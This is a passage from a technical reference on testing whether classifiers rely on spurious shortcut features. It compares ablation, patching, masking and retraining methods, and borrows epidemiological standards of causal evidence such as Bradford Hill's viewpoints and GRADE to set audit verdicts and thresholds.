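Intervening on the feature and the input together is often more informative than intervening on either alone. In a made-up example, pasting a token into an X-ray raises the pneumonia score from 30 to 42. The auditor pastes the token again but holds the feature at the value it had without the token, and the score rises only to 33. So 9 of the 12 points depend on the feature, and the other 3 reach the output by other routes. If the score had still risen to 41, the classifier would rely on the token but hardly at all on this feature, and ablating the feature would leave the shortcut almost intact.

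### Activity does not determine the effect of an edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a feature with a strong association may not have a strong effect, however much data the analyst has. Analysts usually assume that it does when they find a feature through its activity and then intervene on it.

Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt, and the output always equals them both. The network might copy the first activation, copy the second, or compute three times the first minus twice the second. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because the two activations never differ. Raising the first activation by 1 and leaving the second alone would distinguish them, because the output would rise by 1, 0 or 3, respectively.

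If an edit moves a network's activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the analyst knows more about the network's computation. Correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients all have this limitation. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation, partly because each comparison group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten dimensions.

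Someone with the weights does know more, because they can compute gradients. If an edit changes the activations H by Δ(H), its approximate effect on the output F is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

which is the edit multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, averaged over prompts. One backward pass per prompt provides the sensitivities for every feature at once.

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with a linear probe's in four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

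The probe's figures look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe read only the last position of the prompt, where many features were never active, so it often predicted no change. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

The gap also affects which features an analyst would choose. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

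Gradients accurately predict the effects of moderate edits only. When Guo and colleagues steered each feature at its maximum observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every feature. At five times that level, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. An auditor could therefore use gradients to screen thousands of features, then ablate the few that seem to matter.

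### How often ablation supports a feature's name

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a feature associated with a concept also has a matching effect. The researchers trained four SAEs on two small Pythia language models. They matched each feature to the next word (or part of a word) that was most over-represented when the feature was active, then took the 150 features with the strongest over-representation from each SAE.

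To test a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the activations and calculated

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error,

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction error at places where the feature's word comes next, and ΔL_other is the increase everywhere else. A feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. The subtraction matters because ablating any active feature may damage predictions in general.

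Each feature also had three matched control features from the same layer, which were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with different words. The researchers ablated these controls and measured the effect on the original feature's word. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% for the matched controls under a majority rule over the three. The first control alone passed 2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with a threshold of 1.96.

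Enrichment is informative because removing equally active features almost never had the same specific effect. The 55% of features that failed are harder to interpret, because either they lack the effect their names suggest or the test missed it.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers ran a positive control in which they ablated the direction that should most affect the word in question, the gradient of the word's own score. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger model, the control often failed. At one layer, ablating the direction damaged predictions of the word less than other predictions in 93% of cases, so a failed test there is weak evidence that a feature has no effect. Counting only the smaller model, 40% of the enriched features passed and none of the matched controls did.

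The result also depends on the type of intervention. In the test that activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of the 65% may have passed only because activating them disturbed the model generally.

The researchers set their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls but revised the method in several ways after seeing the result. The first run gave 46% for enriched features and 7% for controls, so the large gap doesn't depend on the revisions, but the near-zero control rate does. The researchers also excluded 191 of the 600 selected features because the words tied to those features were too rare in the test texts. Counting the excluded features as failures would lower the 45% to 31%.

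### Ablating the features that people judge irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used ablation to repair a classifier that had learned a shortcut. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, using gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each one.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
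3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same data, to recover accuracy lost in step 3.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Step 1 produced 67 features. They judged 55 of these irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated words, and ablated all 55. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, which would ideally be 50%.

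| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on gender and that the 55 features accounted for most of that reliance. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, because Marks and colleagues ablated them as a group. They also judged the features' relevance themselves, and they knew gender was the unwanted cue because they had built the dataset. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may do worse.

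*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes an automated version called spurious correlation removal. A program takes the person's place and ablates the features most closely tied to a probe for the unwanted attribute. The score is

(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased),

where A_biased and A_ablated are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of one trained directly on the intended concept. The test doesn't include the further training of step 4, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means that it recovered none. On the figures above, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

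In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this score on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. One dictionary was perfect because Chanin built it from those directions. With ten features ablated, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower than worse ones. On a real language model, with ten features ablated, two of the four SAEs scored lower as their training progressed. Chanin recommends not using the score.

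These failures may occur because the program always ablates a fixed number of features. If it ablates ten, but a perfect dictionary has only one feature for the unwanted attribute, the other nine ablations could remove something useful. These problems don't undermine the result of Marks and colleagues, who measured accuracy directly on biographies with known labels. But a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has separate features for, say, the metal token and the disease.

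### Masking part of the image

Editing the input requires no SAE and no guess about which feature to ablate. Winkler and colleagues did this physically by photographing the same moles with and without ink. A cruder test is to black out the part of the image that doctors use and see whether the classifier still works.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used 93,203 chest X-rays to compare classifiers trained on full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle, which also hides their shape. Even with the rectangle, classifiers trained on images without the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 0.72 for a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the X-ray view.

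This shows that the rest of the image predicts the disease, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. To test whether one does, Sourget and colleagues evaluated the classifier trained on full images. For all five conditions they studied, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. Its training data contained no blacked-out images, which may partly explain its poor performance on isolated lungs. But it did better on the images without lungs, which were also unlike its training data.

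Some signs of disease may remain visible around the lungs, since effusion collects at their edge. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to diagnose a sample of the images. The resident found only 2 of the 35 cases in images without lungs, so the classifier was probably using cues with no medical meaning.

They also studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Here, masking produced no sign of a shortcut. The AUC was 0.68 for classifiers trained and tested on full photographs, 0.78 with only the disc visible, and 0.58 with the disc removed along its outline. It fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, with a rectangle over the disc. An auditor looking only at performance would conclude that the classifiers use the right part of the eye.

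But a classifier can rely on the right part of an image and still use the wrong property of it. To check for glaucoma, doctors compare the size of the optic disc with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone doesn't indicate the disease. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one class of images. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the classifier trained on isolated discs to 1.0, so the size of the visible region was enough to separate the two classes completely.

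In this experiment, a larger mask also reveals tissue around the disc, which may have affected the classifier's output. Sourget and colleagues also ran it on classifiers trained on masked images, and these might be more sensitive to the edge of the visible area than a classifier trained on full photographs. Even without these problems, masking can only locate the region a classifier uses, so to test a property within that region, the auditor has to change the property itself.

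### Shortcut testing

Retraining tests how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data. Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals in the training data, and Rane and colleagues retrained their brain-scan network on people whose sex and drinking were uncorrelated.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how strongly a network encodes the patient's age by adding a second output that predicts age and changing that output's weight in training. A positive weight pushes the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative weight pushes it to discard information about age. They trained 125 networks to detect effusion, using five random seeds for each of 25 weights.

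For each network, Brown and colleagues measured how accurately a linear predictor could read age from the network's features, and how much the network's true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. If networks that encode age more strongly also perform more unevenly across ages, age encoding is probably contributing to the unevenness, which they take as the sign of a shortcut.

They repeated this on two altered versions of the data and applied the same method to a classifier of skin conditions. The table shows the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unevenness of performance. Lower error indicates stronger encoding of age, so a negative correlation means stronger encoding goes with less even performance.

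| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, difference increased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results also show that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which they could read age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have flagged them all alike. The average disparity in performance was 1.6% per decade of age for the networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the larger age difference.

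Brown and colleagues found no significant sign of a shortcut in the acne classifier, although acne was closely related to age and the classifier encoded age strongly and performed unevenly. They suggest other possible causes of the uneven performance, such as acne looking different in older patients. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, but the difference between them is too small to be good grounds for opposite conclusions.

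Their definition of a shortcut also differs from the statistical one. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, even if the attribute is a cause of the disease. This definition suits age, which raises the risk of many conditions. It also means the test doesn't address the association claim.

Because the test applies to a way of training models, and each of the 125 networks may use different features, it can't show that a flagged feature in the original network carries the shortcut. Brown and colleagues add that the correlation is unreliable unless the weights produce a wide range of encoding. Pushing a network to discard age may also remove real signs of disease that change with age, which could itself affect fairness.

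### Why an edit is not a randomised trial

Randomisation ensures that the patients who take a drug are similar to those who don't. Running the same input with and without an edit gives an even closer match, because the two runs are identical until the edit. But a drug trial also has to give the right drug at a realistic dose. Similarly, an edit to a network has to change the intended feature by a realistic amount. Edits often fail to do this, in four main ways.

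| Problem | Possible mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit creates activations that the model never produces | Reporting an effect that does not occur on real inputs | Use values from real inputs, and try several sizes of edit |
| Backup components take over | Missing real reliance | Hold later components fixed, and edit the input as well |
| The edit opens a normally unused pathway | Crediting a feature that the model does not use | Remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and repeat |
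| The edit moves several concepts at once | Crediting the effect to the wrong concept | Measure other concepts, and edit matched control features |

**Unnatural activations.** Although an SAE feature is often inactive, setting it to zero in an image that contains a token may create a combination of activations the network has never processed, because other activations still reflect the token. A safer edit replaces the feature's value with one from a similar image without a token, preferably from the same hospital. The auditor can also vary the size of the edit. If the output changes only when the feature is at five times its normal maximum, the result is weak evidence about real images.

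**Backup components.** Some later parts of a language model are normally inactive but take over when an earlier part is ablated. The output then hardly changes, even though the model relied on the earlier part before the ablation. One check is to ablate the feature while holding later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate. This also blocks the feature's normal effects through those components, so it measures only the direct effect. A second check is to remove the token from the image. If this changes the score far more than ablating the feature does, the information is reaching the output by another route.

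An ablation can also have no effect because the feature was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied a small artificial model with 22 well-represented concepts. For 17 of these, a poorly trained SAE had a feature whose direction closely matched the concept but which never activated when the concept was present. A well-trained SAE had two such cases.

Some null results from ablation arise because the model stores two concepts as opposite directions, such as +v and −v. An SAE feature can only be zero or positive, so a feature for +v is zero when the other concept is present. Ablating it then changes nothing, but steering along −v strongly affects the second concept. Before interpreting a null result, the auditor should confirm that the feature was active on the test inputs and measure how much the ablation changed the activations.

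**Patching illusions.** Patching replaces part of the activations in one run with values from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching along a single direction can control the output even if the model normally uses a different one. They use a toy network that turns an input x into three activations and adds them up with different weights:

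h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third activation carries the signal. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

When x is 1, the auditor might patch in values from a run where x was 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations then change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input perfectly, although it never changed h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has made h₂ nonzero and activated a pathway that the network otherwise never uses.

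Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and the correct next word was the recipient's name. They used optimisation to search one MLP layer for a direction that represents the order of the two names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

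The layer's 3,072 activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They applied the same check to a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so that direction passed. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

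A direction is suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole layer, but this comparison isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

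According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that these effects can still be meaningful. That may be true for someone who wants to control a model, but the claim that the model relies on a feature is about what it does with ordinary inputs. An effect through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate doesn't support that claim.

**Several concepts at once.** Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 Small using 83 concepts from unrelated subjects. A handful of features were the closest match for dozens of these concepts. Ablating such a feature could change the output for reasons unrelated to the name an analyst gave it. Image edits have the same problem, because pasting in a metal token also covers whatever was underneath and adds a sharp edge.

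For image edits, the auditor can paste a plain patch of the token's size and brightness in the same place. If the patch raises the pneumonia score as much as the token does, the increase isn't specific to the token. For feature edits, the auditor can check whether the edit also changes predictions unrelated to the token, as the S score above does for words.

Matched control features are a broader safeguard. The auditor chooses several features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly as the token feature but don't respond to tokens, and ablates each one on the same images. If ablating the controls lowers the pneumonia score by 8 to 12 points, a 10-point drop from ablating the token feature is unremarkable. Ablating a control should also change the activations about as much as ablating the token feature does, because a larger change may do more damage regardless of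 what the feature represents.

A null result needs a positive control. The auditor can train a copy of the classifier on images where the token perfectly predicts pneumonia, edit images to confirm that the copy relies on the token, and then run the same feature search and ablation on the copy. If ablation misses this planted shortcut, its null result on the original classifier is not evidence that the original has no shortcut.

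## Decide what evidence is enough

An auditor who has run several of these tests may have a matched comparison, some negative controls and a few ablations that don't all agree. Researchers have no shared standard for how much evidence is enough to call a feature a shortcut. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, has no widely enforced standard for auditing any kind of experiment. The paper cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

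### Partial standards

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) proposes an explicit rule for text classifiers. A language model suggests surface patterns, such as a negation in the second of two sentences, and writes each as a short automated test to run on every text. The pattern must be associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The classifier counts as exploiting the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant.

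Ravuru and Srivastava applied the rule to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT exploited nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa exploited six. Neither model exploited the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold in the data.

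The rule is less informative about film reviews. By this rule, the classifier exploited none of the 13 patterns tested, although they were strongly associated with the ratings. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because the words in these patterns express the sentiment the classifier should detect. But the rewriting kept the sentiment, presumably by replacing one positive word with another, so the result shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on a particular word. It could still rely on such words in general.

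*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests a set of checks on criteria that predict people's preferences, including some planted artifacts. The checks cleared all 112 criteria that measured quality. For one planted artifact, the AUC fell from 0.70 overall to 0.50 within groups where the artifact was constant, while a genuine criterion stayed at 0.59. But the statistical checks flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria. A blind review of what each criterion measured had to catch the rest, so the method still depends heavily on human or machine judgment about meaning.

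*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead distinguishes six levels of claim:

1. The activations carry information about the feature.
2. A specified type of decoder can recover it.
3. The analyst has identified its direction.
4. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
5. Editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The explanation predicts the results of experiments that nobody used to build it.

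A successful probe supports a claim at level 2, but claiming that a model relies on a feature requires evidence at level 5. All six levels concern the network, so even level 6 evidence would not establish that the token and pneumonia are only spuriously associated.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists practical requirements for methods that audit shortcuts. For example, a method should work without annotated shortcuts and provide evidence about a whole dataset as well as single images. These requirements help an auditor choose a method but don't determine how strong its results must be.

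### Lin and Liu's audit of published papers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether interpretability papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. For example, patching supports a claim about how a model normally works only if the patch doesn't activate a pathway the model otherwise leaves unused.

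They found no section dedicated to these assumptions in any of the ten papers. Six papers discussed the assumptions partially and four not at all. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three included some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score, such as how much an ablation changes the output, as causal support without separately stating the necessary assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two kept scores and assumptions separate. Both were critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

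Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and other metadata. The table shows how often they agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
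|---|---|---|
| What type of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders again found no dedicated section. But abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so this adds little to the result for the first ten papers. A validation score took the place of assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

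They interpret the low agreement about assumptions as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa for the question about assumptions was only 0.08 against the earlier codes.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, since readers can't evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu ask researchers to do five things:

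1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

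An auditor who ablates the metal-token feature could state the assumption that no backup component takes over, and test it by holding later components fixed. The auditor could also explain that the measured effect would be too small if the assumption were false.

Lin and Liu limit their norm to papers that make causal claims, which is their reply to researchers who may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need such formalities. They accept that the required sections could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues similarly warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The norm also leaves readers to judge how much evidence is enough.

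### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists have long debated how much evidence is enough. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking and lung cancer, listed nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. He rejected hard-and-fast rules and thought none of the nine was conclusive or indispensable. He meant them to help decide whether another explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. He thought significance tests could not settle this because they assess only the role of chance.

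Some researchers have used the list as a scorecard anyway. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* awards one point for each viewpoint satisfied, so an analogy counts as much as an experiment, and it treats seven to nine points as high confidence.

The viewpoints differ greatly in how well they carry over to a network.

| Viewpoint | Equivalent in a model audit | How well it carries over |
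|---|---|---|
| Strength | Ablating the feature has a much larger effect than ablating matched controls | Well for reliance, but strong confounding can also produce a strong association in the data |
| Consistency | The result recurs with other seeds, methods and hospitals | Partly, because repeated analyses can share a bias |
| Specificity | Editing the feature changes the pneumonia score but not unrelated outputs | Partly, because a real shortcut may affect many outputs |
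| Temporality | The feature is active before the output | Well, because the network computes in a fixed order |
| Dose-response | Larger edits have larger effects | Well for realistic edits, poorly for observed activity |
| Plausibility | Experts can explain the link | Useful for the association, poor for reliance |
| Coherence | The conclusion fits other knowledge of the data and model | Poorly, because it is hard to separate from plausibility |
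| Experiment | The auditor edits the feature or the input, or retrains the model | Very well |
| Analogy | Similar models use the same cue | Poorly |

**Dose-response.** Hill reported annual lung cancer deaths of 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who didn't smoke, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. This steady rise seems to support an effect of smoking, but *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) notes that confounding can easily produce such a pattern. Suppose three hospitals use small, medium and large metal tokens and have pneumonia rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. Pneumonia rates will rise with token size, although the tokens have no effect on pneumonia.

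If the auditor sets the feature's activity, the hospital can't cause the gradient. Even then, the lack of a gradient doesn't rule out that the network relies on the feature, because it may respond only once the feature passes some threshold.

**Specificity.** Hill's example was a nickel refinery in Wales. Over ten years, 16 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, where he would have expected about one, and 11 died of nasal cancer, where he would have expected less than one. Another 67 died of causes other than cancer, close to the expected 72. This pattern strongly suggested a cause in the refinery. But one cause can have many effects, and Hill noted that milk could spread diseases as different as scarlet fever and typhoid. Similarly, a feature that identifies the hospital could affect every diagnosis a classifier makes. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest that negative controls may be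 more useful than looking for specificity.

**Plausibility and analogy.** Knowing why a metal token doesn't cause pneumonia is little help to a radiologist in predicting which cues a classifier will use. Sourget and colleagues' classifiers could detect disease in X-rays after the lungs had been removed from the images, which few radiologists would have thought plausible. Analogy with other models isn't a reliable guide either. Three of the patterns that BERT exploited had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same dataset.

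### Triangulation

When several studies agree, they may all share the same bias. *COSMOS-E* (Dekkers, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of beta-carotene, a pigment in fruit and vegetables. Observational studies consistently linked diets rich in it to fewer cardiovascular deaths, but randomised trials of supplements found no benefit. The link in the observational studies was probably due to a healthy lifestyle rather than to beta-carotene.

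Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches whose main biases are different and unrelated, which they call triangulation. They set five minimum criteria:

1. Researchers compare at least two such approaches.
2. The approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison takes account of how long and when the exposure occurred.
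4. Researchers state the main biases of each approach.
5. Where possible, they also state the direction of each bias, and ideally some of the biases have opposite directions.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends that, before they begin, researchers choose complementary approaches that differ in method, population or measurements.

Matching, weighting and regression on the same data don't count as triangulation because, as Lawlor and colleagues explain, all three would share the same unmeasured confounding and measurement errors. Several SAEs trained on the same X-rays don't count either, for the same reason.

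For the metal token, an auditor could both ablate the token's feature and paste a token into images. Ablation is likely to understate reliance if backup components compensate, while pasting is likely to overstate it if the classifier reacts to the pasted edge. If both change the pneumonia score by about 10 points, neither bias is likely to be large. If pasting has a larger effect, the results don't necessarily conflict, because the token can also affect the score through other features.

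The third criterion, on the timing of exposure, matters when comparing ablation with retraining. Ablation removes a feature from a finished model, whereas retraining on balanced data changes what the model learns. Dekkers and colleagues describe a similar difference in epidemiology. When studies use genetic variants to estimate the effects of an exposure, they measure lifelong exposure, while ordinary studies usually measure exposure from some later point. Ablation and retraining may therefore give different results that are both correct.

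### GRADE

Reviewers of medical evidence often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, unexplained inconsistency, imprecision, publication bias or indirectness (the studies don't quite match the question). They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if it follows a dose-response pattern, or if it appears even though the remaining confounding would tend to hide it.

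Lan and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent for interpretability but don't adapt it. An adaptation could separately rate the evidence for the association, reliance and meaning claims. Evidence of reliance from a well-controlled ablation might start at high, because each image serves as its own comparison. The auditor could lower the rating one level if the ablation created activations that the model never normally produces, and another level, to low, if the confidence interval was also wide. Evidence for the association from hospital records would start at low.

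Raising a rating because an effect is large needs particular care. According to Shimonovich and colleagues, GRADE treats a risk ratio between 2 and 5 as large. In the made-up data from North and South, the risk ratio for token and pneumonia was 3.8, but the association was entirely due to the hospital. Neither low certainty in an effect nor a low E-value is evidence that there is no effect. Evidence of no effect requires an estimate close to zero with a narrow confidence interval.

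### A verdict for each flag

The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether auditors who use it reach the same verdicts.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real shortcut** | The attribute is only spuriously associated with the outcome, and the feature responds to it. Realistic edits to the attribute and to the feature each change the output by enough to matter, and by more than control edits do. | The attribute causes the outcome or results from it, or matched controls have the same effect. |
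| **Association in the data that the model does not use** | The association recurs in new data. Edits to both the attribute and the feature have effects too small to matter, and the same tests detect a planted shortcut. | A realistic edit has an effect large enough to matter, including when backup components can't compensate. |
| **Response to a risk** | The risk comes before the feature or attribute. Comparing cases at the same level of risk removes or reverses the association with harm, and an intervention doesn't show that the feature or attribute causes harm. | Removing the feature or attribute reduces harm in the same cases. |
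| **Artifact of the analysis** | The flag is equally strong in a suitable null test, or disappears when a defensible detail of the method changes. A sensitive intervention finds no matching reliance. | The flag survives a better null test, and an intervention confirms reliance. |
| **Undetermined** | The results are too imprecise, they conflict for no known reason, or the data lack the necessary comparison. | New evidence meets the minimum for another verdict. |

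The verdicts apply only to the original flag, so rejecting it doesn't rule out other shortcuts in the model. If the token affects the score through other features, the auditor should report the shortcut and withdraw only the claim about the flagged feature.

A verdict of "response to a risk" doesn't mean that relying on the feature is harmless, as the chest drains showed. Fel and colleagues instructed their language model to treat drains as spurious because drains aren't themselves evidence of pneumothorax. They told it to count the edge of a collapsed lung as genuine evidence and to place ordinary anatomy, such as ribs, near the middle of the scale. An auditor who shares their concern can still give that verdict, but should state separately whether the classifier relies on drains and why that matters for its intended use.

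An auditor who has only a fixed set of images will probably often reach a verdict of "undetermined", because the images may lack the overlap needed to separate the token's effect from the hospital's. "Undetermined" is also the right verdict when an ablation finds no effect and the auditor has not run a positive control.

### Set the thresholds in advance

Terms such as "enough to matter" are useful only if the auditor defines them before seeing the results. If an auditor decides that a change of less than 3 points in the pneumonia score, in either direction, is too small to matter, the null range is −3 to 3. The conclusion then depends on where the confidence interval falls relative to that range.

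| Change in score (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 points | The model relies on the feature |
| −1 to 2 points | Any reliance is too small to matter |
| 0.5 to 1.5 points | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 1 to 6 points | Undetermined |

The limit should depend on the model's use. An average change of 3 points might alter almost no diagnoses in one hospital but many in another where patients' scores cluster near the cut-off for treatment. The auditor could count how many decisions would change at different effect sizes and choose the limit accordingly. There is no reason to expect the 0.03 that Ravuru and Srivastava used to suit a medical classifier.

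The auditor should also fix the main analysis in advance and check whether other reasonable choices would change the verdict. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does this for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Its 7,561 analyses of the same model and task led to nine different claims. The most common, a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers, came from 41% of the analyses, while 28% pointed to a small mechanism in the late layers. If pₖ is the share of analyses that support claim k, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

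F = 1 − Σ pₖ² = 0.73.

The limit set in advance was 0.20. An analyst who ran only one of these analyses could not have known that another reasonable one would probably give a different answer.

### Missed shortcuts and useful features

How much evidence an auditor needs before acting also depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the flagged feature is a harmful shortcut, M the cost of leaving such a shortcut in place, and R the cost of removing a useful feature. If the only options are to remove the feature or keep it, removal has the lower expected cost when

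p × M > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (M + R).

If missing a shortcut would be nine times as harmful as removing a feature by mistake, the auditor should remove the feature once p exceeds 10%, but if the reverse is true, p has to exceed 90%. In the earlier made-up example, removing the caution feature nearly doubled the number of harmful outputs, so removing it by mistake would do a lot of harm. There may be less risky options than removal, such as monitoring the feature or collecting images from another hospital.

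These consequences should affect what an auditor recommends, but not what the auditor concludes about the feature. Hill thought that scientists should judge the evidence on its merits, but that relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness. Similarly, an auditor can call a flag undetermined and still recommend against using the classifier in an emergency department.

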